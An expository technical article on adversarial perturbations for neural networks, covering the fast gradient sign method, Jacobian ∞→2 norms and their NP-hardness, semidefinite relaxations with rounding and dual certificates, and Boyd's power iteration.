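# Fast approximate adversarial attacks from the Jacobian, compared with semidefinite programming

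## Adversarial examples, the Jacobian and matrix norms

An adversarial example is an input to a trained model, such as a photograph, that an attacker has altered slightly to make the model's output badly wrong. If x is the original input and η (eta) is the alteration, called the adversarial perturbation, the model receives x + η. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the output of the image classifier GoogLeNet with a perturbation no larger at any pixel than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

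Finding the worst perturbation is difficult because a neural network is a nonlinear function of thousands or millions of inputs. A common shortcut replaces the network near x with a linear approximation. The Jacobian is the matrix of that approximation's coefficients, and the worst perturbation for the approximation is the one that this matrix stretches most. The difficulty of this simpler problem depends on how one measures the perturbation and the resulting change in output. In one case that matters in practice, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method exists unless P = NP. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, bounds the answer but scales badly with input size, so researchers have looked for faster approximations.

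### Budgets

Without a limit on η the attack is trivial, since the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Ideally the limit would be that a person notices nothing. Nobody can write that condition as a formula, so researchers cap a norm of η at a small number ε, the budget. Three norms are common:

- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length.
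- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any single entry.

Changing every pixel of a 28 × 28 greyscale image (784 pixels) by 0.1 gives a perturbation of ℓ∞ size 0.1, ℓ2 size 2.8 and ℓ1 size 78.4. An ℓ∞ budget therefore lets the attacker move every pixel a little, whereas an ℓ1 budget favours large changes to a few pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues justified the ℓ∞ budget by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. Experimenters often allow much larger changes. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, arguing that the pixels are nearly all black or white and that people can still read the altered digits easily.

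### The first-order approximation

Let f be a network with n inputs and m outputs. Its Jacobian J at the input x is the table of m rows and n columns whose entry in row i and column k is the rate at which output i changes with input k. For small η,

f(x + η) ≈ f(x) + Jη.

For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁² + x₂, x₁x₂) and x = (1, 3), so that f(x) = (4, 3). The rows of J at x are (2, 1) and (3, 1). For η = (0.1, 0.1), the approximation gives an output change of (0.3, 0.4), of length 0.5. The actual output is (4.31, 3.41), a change of (0.31, 0.41), of length 0.514. Making the perturbation ten times smaller reduces the error in each output a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001. Experiments are needed to determine whether the approximation is still good for a real network at the perturbation sizes attackers use.

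For a layered network the Jacobian has a simple structure, which Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, write out. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function entry by entry. Linearising the layers one after another gives

J = D_L W_L ⋯ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of that layer's activation function at the current input.

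Multiplying out the chain is often impossible because J is too large. An autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it) for colour images of 680 × 480 pixels has 979,200 inputs and as many outputs, so J has close to a trillion entries. An attack usually needs only the products of J or its transpose with vectors, and automatic differentiation, which is also used to compute gradients for training, can compute these without storing J. Forward mode computes Jv by propagating a vector v through the layers from input to output. Reverse mode, of which backpropagation is a special case, computes Jᵀu by propagating a vector u from output to input.

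Each product takes roughly as much computation as one forward or one backward pass through the network, though the exact multiple depends on the program. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2022) puts the typical running time, including the function's own evaluation, at 1 to 3 times that of a plain evaluation for forward mode and 5 to 10 times for reverse mode. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives 4 to 5 times as the usual figure for a full gradient in reverse mode. The documentation of JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, gives about three times as many arithmetic operations as a plain evaluation for either mode. Reverse mode also has to store intermediate results, so its memory use grows with the depth of the network.

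A forward product with a one-hot vector gives one column of J, and a reverse product gives one row. Computing the full matrix therefore takes n forward products or m reverse products, about a million either way for the autoencoder above. A method that needs only twenty products is practical at that size.

### One output: the fast gradient sign method

Classification is the easy case because the attacker can aim at a single number. A classifier assigns a score to each class, and its training loss condenses those scores into one measure of how wrong the answer is. The Jacobian of the loss has only one row, the gradient g, and to first order a perturbation changes the loss by gᵀη, the sum of the products gₖηₖ. If no entry of η may exceed ε in absolute value, then

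gᵀη ≤ |g₁||η₁| + … + |gₙ||ηₙ| ≤ ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁.

Both inequalities become equalities when ηₖ = ε · sign(gₖ) for every k, so this is the best perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes only one backward pass because the best change to each pixel does not depend on the changes to the others.

The ℓ1 norm is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm, and the same argument works for other budgets. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) gives the solution for a general ℓp budget, where the largest first-order change is ε‖g‖_q with q = p/(p − 1). The best perturbation points along the gradient under an ℓ2 budget and changes only the entry where the gradient is largest in magnitude under an ℓ1 budget.

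The bound ε‖g‖₁ also shows why tiny changes to the inputs can have a large effect on the output. It sums a contribution from every input, so for a fixed ε and a fixed average slope magnitude, it grows in proportion to n. With random noise of ±ε per pixel, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical effect is only ε‖g‖₂. For 784 pixels with slopes of equal magnitude, the effect of FGSM is 28 times as large as the typical effect of such noise.

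For logistic regression, a linear classifier, FGSM gives the exact worst-case perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. At the same ε, a nonlinear network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, so one linear step was a strong attack on that network too.

The same algebra estimates the budget an attacker needs. Let L be the classifier's margin, its score for the predicted class minus its best score for any other. To first order, a perturbation within ε can close the margin only if ε‖∇L‖₁ is at least L, so L/‖∇L‖₁ estimates the smallest budget that works. Balda and colleagues averaged this ratio over test images and obtained 0.061 for LeNet-5, a small network for MNIST, and 0.002 for a 40-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. DeepFool,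 an attack that linearises the network repeatedly, needed budgets of 0.164 and 0.010 to fool the same two networks on more than 99% of images. Those budgets are larger, as expected, because they must be enough for nearly every image and not just the average one, but both measures give the same ranking of the four networks tested.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats FGSM in smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each step and projecting the result back into the box of inputs whose entries each differ from the original's by at most ε. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from many random starting points in that box and found that the final losses were close together.

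### Many outputs: regression

Many networks perform regression tasks, returning an array of numbers that should be close to a target. An autoencoder rebuilds its input image, a colourisation network adds colour to a greyscale picture, and a reconstruction network turns a scanner's measurements into an image. These tasks have no class boundary to cross, so the attacker tries to change the output as much as possible.

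Balda and colleagues point out that FGSM fails when the loss is the squared error ‖y − f(x + η)‖², where y is the correct output. The attacker usually does not know y (the true colours of the picture, for example) and has to use the network's own answer f(x) instead. The gradient of the loss at η = 0, which is −2Jᵀ(y − f(x)), is then zero, so FGSM has no signs to use. One remedy is to take the gradient at a random point close to x. The other is to approximate the loss by its first nonzero term, ‖Jη‖², and look for the η within budget that makes Jη longest.

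The p→q norm of a matrix J, written ‖J‖_{p→q}, is the largest ℓq norm of Jη over all η with ℓp norm at most 1. If J is the Jacobian and the perturbation η has ℓp norm at most ε, the largest first-order change in the output, measured in Euclidean length, is ε‖J‖_{p→2}.

With several outputs, the entries of η interact. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed this for classifiers with many classes, where usually no single perturbation aligns with the weight vectors of all the classes. In the small example above, with rows (2, 1) and (3, 1), both outputs change most when the two inputs move in the same direction, so the same choice of signs is best for both. If the last entry is −1 instead, the first output still changes most when the inputs move in the same direction, but the second changes most when they move in opposite directions. Moving them in the same direction gives Jη = (3, 2), of length 3.61,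 and moving them in opposite directions gives (1, 4), of length 4.12. The better sign for the second input therefore depends on both outputs and on the sign of the first input. In an image, the better sign for one pixel's perturbation depends on the signs for all the other pixels.

The length of Jη is a convex function of η, so its maximum over a region with flat sides lies at a corner. The ℓ1 region has 2n corners, each putting the whole budget on a single entry with either sign. The ℓ∞ box has 2ⁿ corners, one for each pattern of signs. For 784 pixels, the ℓ1 region has 1,568 corners, while the ℓ∞ box has about 10²³⁶, too many to check one by one.

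The table gives the norms that matter most for attacks, with their values for the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (3, 1).

| Norm | What it equals | Value in the example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2→2 | largest singular value of J | 3.86 | easy |
| 1→2 | length of the longest column | 3.61 | easy |
| ∞→∞ | largest sum of absolute values in a row | 4 | easy |
| ∞→2 | greatest Euclidean length of Jη over all sign patterns η | 5 | NP-hard |
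| ∞→1 | greatest sum of absolute values of Jη over all sign patterns η | 7 | NP-hard |

The ∞→∞ norm is easy to compute despite the 2ⁿ corners of the ℓ∞ ball because it depends only on the largest output in absolute value, so one can apply the sign rule to each row separately and keep the largest result. *Estimating the matrix p → q norm* (Guth, Maldague and Urschel, 2023) lists the only cases with efficient methods for arbitrary matrices, which are when p = 1, when q = ∞, and when p = q = 2. These cases cover six of the nine norms built from ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The other three are ∞→2, ∞→1 and 2→1, and the last is the ∞→2 problem for the transposed matrix.

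Matrices without negative entries are an exception. *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (Objois and Vladu, 2025) gives a fast algorithm for them, covering norms that are hard to compute in general. The algorithm also works for any matrix that becomes non-negative after flipping the signs of whole rows and columns. The matrix in the table is of this kind, which is why its ∞→2 norm was easy to find, but there is no reason to expect the same of a trained network's Jacobian.

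Here, "ℓ∞ Jacobian norm" always means the ∞→2 norm, where each entry of the input change is bounded and the output change is measured in Euclidean length. It does not mean the ∞→∞ norm, which many textbooks call the ∞-norm of a matrix.

### Attacks and certificates

An estimate of a norm that is hard to compute can be too low or too high, and its use depends on which. The earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (3, −1) has an ∞→2 norm of 4.12. Trying only the sign pattern (+, +) gives 3.61, which is a lower bound on the norm, and also gives a perturbation η that an attacker can use immediately. Running the network on x + η shows the actual damage, however crude the method used to find η.

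A defender needs an upper bound on the change in the outputs. The row sums of absolute values are 3 and 4, so no perturbation within a budget of 1 can change the two outputs by more than 3 and 4 respectively, or move the output vector further than √(3² + 4²) = 5. Only an upper bound like this, which holds even for perturbations nobody has tried, can serve as a certificate, a proof that no allowed perturbation does more than a stated amount of damage. A failed attack is not a certificate because, as Mądry and colleagues observe, one can never be sure that a given attack has found the worst example.

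Even an exact Jacobian norm certifies only the linear approximation. In the first example, the norm is 5 and the perturbation budget is 0.1, so the approximation predicts a change of at most 0.5, but the perturbation (0.1, 0.1) changed the network's output by 0.514. To certify the network itself, a defender must also bound the approximation error over the whole box.

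## Before 2017: computing the ℓ∞ norm with semidefinite programming

Optimisation researchers had a good approximate method for the ∞→2 norm before anyone used that norm to attack neural networks. The method solves a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem whose unknown is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The optimum gives an upper bound on the norm, and random rounding turns the solution into a sign pattern that an attacker can use. In 1998 Yurii Nesterov proved that the upper bound is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.253 times the true norm, and no efficient method can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP. The method is slow, but the attack literature greatly overstates its running time for small images.

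### A quadratic form over sign patterns

The squared length of Jx is (Jx)ᵀ(Jx) = xᵀGx, where G = JᵀJ. This matrix has n rows and n columns, and its entry Gᵢⱼ is the dot product of columns i and j of the Jacobian. Written out,

xᵀGx = Σₖ Gₖₖxₖ² + 2 Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Gᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ.

Because the length of Jx is convex in x, its maximum over the box lies at a corner, as noted earlier. Therefore

‖J‖²_{∞→2} = max xᵀGx over all x with entries −1 or 1.

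At a corner every xₖ² equals 1, so the diagonal terms add up to a constant, the sum of the squared column lengths. Random signs achieve this constant on average, because the other terms average to zero. To do better, the attacker wants equal signs on pairs of columns with a positive dot product and opposite signs on pairs with a negative one.

For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (3, −1), G has rows (13, −1) and (−1, 2), and xᵀGx = 15 − 2x₁x₂. Opposite signs give the maximum of 17, and its square root is about 4.12, the norm found earlier by trying both sign patterns. With two columns, the attacker can always choose signs that keep the single cross term from being negative, but with three or more, there may be no choice that does this for every cross term.

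### MaxCut and the limits of approximation

The same conflict appears in MaxCut, a standard graph problem. The task is to split the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Each node u has a sign xᵤ, which is +1 in one group and −1 in the other. For an edge between nodes u and v, (xᵤ − xᵥ)² is 4 if the split cuts the edge and 0 if it does not.

The graph defines a matrix B with one column per node and one row per edge, where the row for the edge between u and v has 1 in column u, −1 in column v and zeros elsewhere. Then ‖Bx‖² is four times the number of edges cut, so the squared ∞→2 norm of B is four times the largest cut. An efficient exact method for computing the norm would therefore solve MaxCut, which is NP-hard. In a triangle, two of the three nodes must share a group, so the largest cut has two edges and the squared norm is 8.

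To show that the attacker's problem is NP-hard, Balda and colleagues cite Jiří Rohn's *Computing the norm ‖A‖∞,1 is NP-hard* (2000), which concerns the ∞→1 norm. Rohn had already proved several problems about norms NP-hard in a 1995 technical report, *NP-Hardness Results for Some Linear and Quadratic Problems*. The MaxCut argument covers both the ∞→1 and ∞→2 norms, because the ∞→1 norm of BᵀB equals the squared ∞→2 norm of B, as explained below.

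An attacker who could get within 1% of the norm would have little need for its exact value, so it matters whether approximating the norm is also NP-hard. Johan Håstad proved that approximating the largest cut to within a factor better than 16/17 is NP-hard. The square root of this bound rules out only factors below about 1.03 for the norm. Briët, Regev and Saket (2014) raised the threshold to √(π/2) ≈ 1.253 in *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem*. Subhash Khot and Assaf Naor had earlier obtained the same threshold, but their proof assumed the Unique Games conjecture.

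Briët and colleagues state their theorem for the 2→1 norm, which is the ∞→2 norm of the transposed matrix. The ∞→2 norm of J and the 2→1 norm of Jᵀ both equal the largest value of uᵀJx over unit vectors u and sign patterns x. For a given x, the best u points along Jx and gives ‖Jx‖₂, and maximising this over x gives the ∞→2 norm of J. For a given u, the best x has the same signs as Jᵀu and gives ‖Jᵀu‖₁, and maximising this over u gives the 2→1 norm of Jᵀ. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, state the result directly for the ∞→2 norm.

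The factor √(π/2) comes from the Gaussian distribution. Take a unit vector a and average |±a₁ ± … ± aₙ| over all choices of signs. If a has only one nonzero entry, the average is 1. If its length is spread over many small entries, the signed sum behaves like a standard Gaussian variable, whose mean absolute value is √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. Briët and colleagues attach a test based on this average to every node of a constraint problem called Smooth Label Cover and link the tests by linear equations. The resulting matrix has norm 1 when some assignment satisfies all the constraints, and norm barely above 0.798 when every assignment violates nearly all of them. Distinguishing the two cases is NP-hard, so approximating the norm within a constant factor below 1/√(2/π) = √(π/2) ≈ 1.253 is also NP-hard.

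The theorem is about worst-case matrices, which encode constraint problems. It leaves open whether the Jacobian of a trained network is nearly as hard. The difficulty also depends on the output norm. Wang and colleagues note that efficient methods can approximate the ∞→q norm within a constant factor when q is at most 2, which includes the Euclidean norm (q = 2), but that for finite q above 2 even an approximation within a nearly polynomial factor is hard.

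### The semidefinite relaxation

The sign patterns are difficult to search because they are isolated points. The relaxation replaces them with a connected, convex set in three steps.

The first step is to rewrite the objective xᵀGx, which is quadratic in x, as a linear function of the matrix X = xxᵀ. This n × n matrix has the entry xᵢxⱼ in row i and column j, so xᵀGx is the sum of all the products GᵢⱼXᵢⱼ, usually written tr(GX).

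The second step is to describe the matrices X that come from sign patterns. They have ones on the diagonal, because xₖ² = 1. They are positive semidefinite, meaning they have no negative eigenvalues. They also have rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of every other. A matrix has all three properties exactly when it equals xxᵀ for some sign pattern x.

Third, drop the rank condition, which is the only one that is not convex. What remains is the semidefinite program

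maximise tr(GX) subject to Xₖₖ = 1 for every k, and X positive semidefinite.

Every sign pattern still gives an allowed X, so the optimum, written S below, is at least ‖J‖²_{∞→2}. Every local optimum of the new problem is also global, and standard methods solve it to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

A matrix X is positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are the dot products of some list of vectors, Xᵢⱼ = vᵢ · vⱼ. Each diagonal entry of X is 1, so each vector has length 1. The original problem assigns −1 or 1 to each input entry, while the relaxed problem assigns it a vector of length 1 in a space of up to n dimensions. The dot product of two such vectors can take any value from −1 to 1, so the relaxation allows compromises between conflicting terms in the objective that signs do not.

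For example, the triangle's matrix G = BᵀB has 2s on the diagonal and −1s elsewhere. Three unit vectors in a plane at 120° to each other have pairwise dot products of −1/2, which gives tr(GX) = 6 + 3 = 9. The best sign pattern gives 8. The relaxation therefore gives an upper bound of 3 on the norm, whose true value is √8 ≈ 2.83.

### The dual problem as a certificate

A defender needs a proof that no sign pattern exceeds the bound. Suppose someone supplies numbers y₁, …, yₙ such that diag(y) − G is positive semidefinite, where diag(y) is the matrix with y on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then for every x in the box,

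xᵀGx ≤ xᵀdiag(y)x = y₁x₁² + … + yₙxₙ² ≤ y₁ + … + yₙ.

The last step holds because every xₖ² is at most 1 and no yₖ can be negative (yₖ is at least Gₖₖ). The sum of the y's is thus an upper bound on the squared norm, and anyone can check it by computing the smallest eigenvalue of one matrix. Looking for the best such bound gives the dual problem:

minimise y₁ + … + yₙ subject to diag(y) − G having no negative eigenvalue.

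Its optimum equals S, the optimum of the relaxation, by strong duality. Strong duality holds because the identity matrix satisfies the constraints on X and has only positive eigenvalues.

For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (3, −1), let y = (14, 3). Every entry of diag(y) − G is then 1, so its eigenvalues are 0 and 2. The certificate is √(14 + 3) ≈ 4.12, which equals the true norm. The row-sum bound in the previous section was 5. For the triangle, y = (3, 3, 3) works and sums to 9, which proves that no arrangement of arrows gives a larger value than the one at 120°.

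Setting every yₖ to the largest eigenvalue of G always gives a valid certificate. The resulting bound is ‖J‖_{∞→2} ≤ √n · ‖J‖_{2→2}, which is 5.12 in the two-column example. The dual problem improves on this bound by allowing a different yₖ for each input entry, with larger values for entries whose columns are long.

In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) need this kind of bound. They start from classifiers proven to resist ℓ2 perturbations of size ε and place a projection matrix Π in front of the network. The combined classifier then resists ℓ∞ perturbations up to ε/‖Π‖_{∞→2}. An underestimate of the norm would make that guarantee false, so they report the vector y as a short proof of the bound.

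### Rounding arrows back to signs

An attacker must instead convert the arrows into signs. Random-hyperplane rounding, which Michel Goemans and David Williamson introduced for MaxCut, draws a vector g with independent standard Gaussian entries and sets xₖ = sign(g · vₖ). Arrows on the same side of the plane perpendicular to g receive the same sign.

Let θ be the angle between vᵢ and vⱼ. A random plane separates them with probability θ/π, so the average of xᵢxⱼ is 1 − 2θ/π. Because θ = arccos(vᵢ · vⱼ), this is the arcsine identity

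E[xᵢxⱼ] = (2/π) arcsin(vᵢ · vⱼ) = (2/π) arcsin(Xᵢⱼ).

Nesterov's guarantee follows in a few lines. The power series of the arcsine is t + t³/6 + 3t⁵/40 + …, with no negative coefficients. Raising every entry of X to the power k leaves a positive semidefinite matrix, because (vᵢ · vⱼ)ᵏ is itself the dot product of two longer vectors, those that list all products of k coordinates of vᵢ and of vⱼ. Hence the matrix with entries arcsin(Xᵢⱼ) − Xᵢⱼ is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices. G is positive semidefinite as well, and the trace of the product of two such matrices is never negative. It follows that

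E[xᵀGx] = (2/π) Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ arcsin(Xᵢⱼ) ≥ (2/π) tr(GX) = (2/π) S.

On average, then, the rounded signs achieve at least 2/π ≈ 64% of the greatest possible squared length. Some sign pattern must do at least as well as the average, which gives

√(2S/π) ≤ ‖J‖_{∞→2} ≤ √S.

The upper bound is at most 25.3% too high. Measured by length, an attack that matches the average achieves at least 79.8% of the largest first-order damage. A single draw can fall below the average, but further draws take little compute once the program has been solved, and the attacker can keep the best one.

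Comparing the value achieved by the rounded signs with S also gives a guarantee for the particular Jacobian, which is often much better than the general one. For the triangle, any plane through the origin that doesn't contain an arrow leaves two arrows on one side and one on the other. Every draw therefore gives the optimal value of 8, although the theorem guarantees only 5.73. An attacker who didn't know the optimum could still tell that 8 is at least 8/9 of it.

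The relaxation has a better worst-case guarantee for MaxCut than for Jacobians in general. If the vectors for an edge's endpoints are at angle θ, a random plane cuts the edge with probability θ/π, while the edge contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to the relaxation's objective. The probability is always at least 0.878 times that contribution, so the expected cut is at least 87.8% of the largest. This edge-by-edge comparison works because all the off-diagonal entries of a graph's G are zero or negative. In a Jacobian, some pairs of columns have positive dot products, so only the weaker 2/π argument applies. *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant* (Heilman, Jones and Malavolta, 2026) credits Alexander Grothendieck with proving that π/2 is the exact worst-case ratio of this relaxation over positive semidefinite matrices, which means that cleverer rounding could not improve the general guarantee.

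### The ∞→1 norm and Grothendieck's constant

The ∞→1 norm of a matrix A is the largest value of xᵀAy when x and y are two separate sign patterns. For A = G = JᵀJ the second pattern is unnecessary. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives xᵀGy = (Jx) · (Jy) ≤ ‖Jx‖‖Jy‖, and neither length can exceed ‖J‖_{∞→2}. Choosing the best x and setting y = x attains the bound, so

‖JᵀJ‖_{∞→1} = ‖J‖²_{∞→2}.

In the two-column example, both sides are 17. A method for the ∞→1 norm therefore also handles the ∞→2 norm, but the reverse is not true in general because most matrices do not have the form JᵀJ.

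The relaxation for a general A replaces the two sign patterns with two families of unit vectors, uᵢ and vⱼ, and maximises the sum of Aᵢⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ). Grothendieck's inequality, from 1953, bounds the ratio of this optimum to the true norm by a constant that does not depend on the size of the matrix. The smallest such constant is Grothendieck's constant, K_G.

Plain hyperplane rounding gives no such guarantee, since A may have eigenvalues of either sign or may not be square. In the late 1970s, Jean-Louis Krivine got around this by first replacing the vectors with new unit vectors whose dot products are sin(c uᵢ · vⱼ), where c = ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.881. The arcsine in the rounding identity then cancels the sine, so the expected product of the signs is exactly (2c/π)(uᵢ · vⱼ). The rounded signs therefore achieve, on average, 2c/π times the relaxed optimum, which proves that K_G ≤ π/(2c) ≈ 1.7822.

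Grothendieck's own upper bound was 2.301, according to the online table *The real Grothendieck constant*. Krivine conjectured that his value was exact, and the conjecture stood until 2011, when Braverman, Makarychev, Makarychev and Naor refuted it without giving a numerical improvement. Davie in 1984 and Reeds in 1991 independently proved a lower bound of 1.6769. The bounds then barely changed until 2026. In August, Saha, Li and colleagues (2026), working with an AI research system of their own design, proved in *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant* that K_G lies between 6π/11 ≈ 1.7136 and 1.7819. In October, Heilman and colleagues, also using AI tools, narrowed the range to between 1.773 and 1.7799. Also in October, Peng (2026) proved a slightly stronger upper bound of 1.77987 in *Certified Fourier rounding for the real Grothendieck inequality*. The exact value is still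 unknown, as *Exact classical bounds of bipartite correlation Bell inequalities using improved branch-and-bound* (Márton, Diviánszky and colleagues, 2026) confirms, though the numerical search by Heilman and colleagues suggests it is about 1.779.

These refinements do not change the guarantee for the linearised attack. Treating ‖J‖²_{∞→2} as an ordinary ∞→1 norm would give a factor of √K_G ≈ 1.33, but the special form of JᵀJ already improves this to 1.253.

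The ∞→1 norm matters to a defender who wants a single bound that holds for all inputs. Wang and colleagues consider a network with a single output and one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Its gradient is Ay, where A combines the two layers' weights and each entry of y is 1 if that unit is active and 0 if not. They treat every pattern y as possible and maximise ‖Ay‖₁ for ℓ∞ perturbations and ‖Ay‖₂ for ℓ2 perturbations. An extra variable converts the zeros and ones into signs, and the semidefinite relaxations are then guaranteed to be within factors of K_G and √(π/2), respectively, of the true maxima. The first relaxation is essentially a program that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had used for certification in 2018 without knowing how far off it could be.

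### Where the n⁶ comes from

Balda and colleagues reject semidefinite programming for fast attacks on large inputs because, they write, its complexity is O(n⁶), though they give no derivation. They cite a 2015 numerical analysis paper for the approach, *Tight Bounds on the Radius of Nonsingularity* by David Hartman and Milan Hladík. The radius in the title is how much the entries of a matrix can change before the matrix stops being invertible. *Regularity radius* (2018) describes the Hartman–Hladík method as a randomised algorithm based on a semidefinite approximation of a matrix norm.

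For a 784-pixel MNIST image, n⁶ is about 2.3 × 10¹⁷. At 10¹³ operations per second, that many operations would take more than six hours. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs, and the same calculation gives over two and a half years. These times only indicate scale, because O-notation omits a constant factor.

The sixth power comes from using a general-purpose interior-point method, the standard type of algorithm for semidefinite programs, without exploiting the structure of this one. An interior-point method takes a sequence of Newton steps, each of which requires solving a system of linear equations. The symmetric matrix X has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries, or 307,720 for MNIST. If the method treats each entry as a separate unknown, the linear system has that many unknowns, and solving it by elimination takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of n², or n⁶. For MNIST, one step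 takes about 10¹⁶ operations, and storing the system's coefficients in double precision takes about 757 gigabytes.

The program has only n constraints, however, one for each diagonal entry, and its dual has only n unknowns. An interior-point method can work on the dual by minimising

y₁ + … + yₙ − μ log det S(y), where S(y) = diag(y) − G,

for smaller and smaller values of μ. The logarithm keeps S(y) from acquiring a negative eigenvalue. The derivative with respect to yₖ is 1 − μ(S(y)⁻¹)ₖₖ, and the second derivative with respect to yₖ and yₗ is μ times the square of the entry (S(y)⁻¹)ₖₗ. A Newton step therefore consists of inverting one n × n matrix, squaring its entries and solving one n × n system, which takes roughly 7n³/3 operations in total. The matrix X comes for free. At the minimum for a given μ, the first derivatives vanish, so μS(y)⁻¹ has ones on its diagonal and satisfies the constraints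 of the original program. The gap between the two objectives is then exactly nμ, which tells the user when to stop.

In theory the number of steps grows in proportion to √n, but in practice a few dozen usually suffice. With fifty steps, an MNIST image takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations, or about six seconds at 10¹⁰ operations per second, and each matrix fits in 5 megabytes. This is about four million times fewer operations than n⁶, so nearly all of the quoted operation count is due to the general-purpose method. Packaged solvers can still be slow at this scale. Awasthi and colleagues found them computationally intensive for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix X, the size required for one colour channel of a 32 × 32 image.

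The objection does hold for large images. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Fifty of the faster steps would take 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, more than the n⁶ estimate for MNIST, and X would fill 181 gigabytes. For the autoencoder with 979,200 inputs, X would fill 7.7 terabytes. The attacker would also have to compute G and solve a new program for every image, because the Jacobian changes with the input. Attacking images this large requires either a solver that never stores X, like the faster semidefinite methods of later years, or an attack that chooses signs without the relaxation.

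## 2017 onward: power iterations that never store the Jacobian

In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) attacked VGG-19, an image classifier with 150,528 inputs whose first pooling layer has 802,816 outputs. Their method stacks the Jacobians of 64 images on top of one another, which gives a matrix with 51,380,224 rows and 150,528 columns, though they report its size as 9,633,792 × 802,816. Either way, it has 7.7 trillion entries and would take about 30 terabytes to store. A single perturbation takes 0.6 megabytes, so they used an iterative method that computes Jacobian products without storing the full matrix.

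### Boyd's power method

David Boyd published the method in 1974, in *The power method for lp norms*. Given a matrix A, it looks for a vector x of ℓp norm 1 that maximizes ‖Ax‖_q. It uses the function ψ_r(z) = sign(z)|z|^(r−1), applied entrywise to vectors, and the exponent p′ for which 1/p + 1/p′ = 1.

1. Choose a starting vector x and divide it by its ℓp norm.
2. Compute b = Ax and record the current value, ‖b‖_q.
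3. Compute d = Aᵀψ_q(b).
4. Replace x with ψ_{p′}(d), divided by its ℓp norm.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the value no longer rises.

The formulas come from maximising yᵀAx over x and y in turn, where y has norm at most 1 in the dual of the ℓq norm. For a fixed x, the best y is a multiple of ψ_q(Ax) and attains the value ‖Ax‖_q. For a fixed y, the objective is linear in x, and the best x is a multiple of ψ_{p′}(Aᵀy). When p = q = 2, both functions leave their argument unchanged, and the iteration becomes the ordinary power method for the largest singular value.

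For the ∞→2 norm, p′ = 1 and q = 2. The function ψ₁ keeps only the signs and ψ₂ changes nothing, so the whole method shrinks to

x ← sign(JᵀJx).

Sign iteration repeatedly replaces x with the signs of the entries of JᵀJx. The vector Jx is the output change that the current signs produce, and entry k of JᵀJx is the dot product of that change with column k of the Jacobian. Each entry of x therefore takes the sign that pushes the output further in the direction of that change, and all entries update at once.

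For the matrix with rows (3, 2, −1) and (0, 2, 1) and starting signs (+, +, +), the output change is (4, 3), which has length 5. Its dot products with the three columns are 12, 14 and −1, so the third sign flips. The output change is then (6, 1), with length 6.08 and dot products 18, 14 and −5. Their signs match the current ones, so the iteration stops. In this case 6.08 is the true norm.

Each step requires one forward product, Jv, and one reverse product, Jᵀu. Khrulkov and Oseledets used reverse-mode differentiation for both. The number vᵀJᵀu is linear in u, so differentiating it with respect to u gives Jv. A step for one image at the second pooling layer of VGG-19 took about 0.06 seconds on one Tesla K80 graphics card.

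### Why the value never falls

Let x be the current sign pattern and z any other, and write G = JᵀJ as before. Then

‖Jz‖² = ‖Jx‖² + 2(z − x)ᵀGx + ‖J(z − x)‖² ≥ ‖Jx‖² + 2(z − x)ᵀGx.

The right-hand side is linear in z and equals ‖Jx‖² at z = x. Sign iteration chooses z = sign(Gx), which maximises the right-hand side. The maximum exceeds ‖Jx‖² by 2(‖Gx‖₁ − xᵀGx), which is never negative, by the same inequality as for FGSM, so the new output change is at least as long as the old one.

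When an entry of Gx is exactly zero, either sign is equally good for the bound, and the iteration should keep the old one. The value then strictly rises whenever a sign changes, so no sign pattern can repeat. Since there are finitely many patterns, the iteration must stop.

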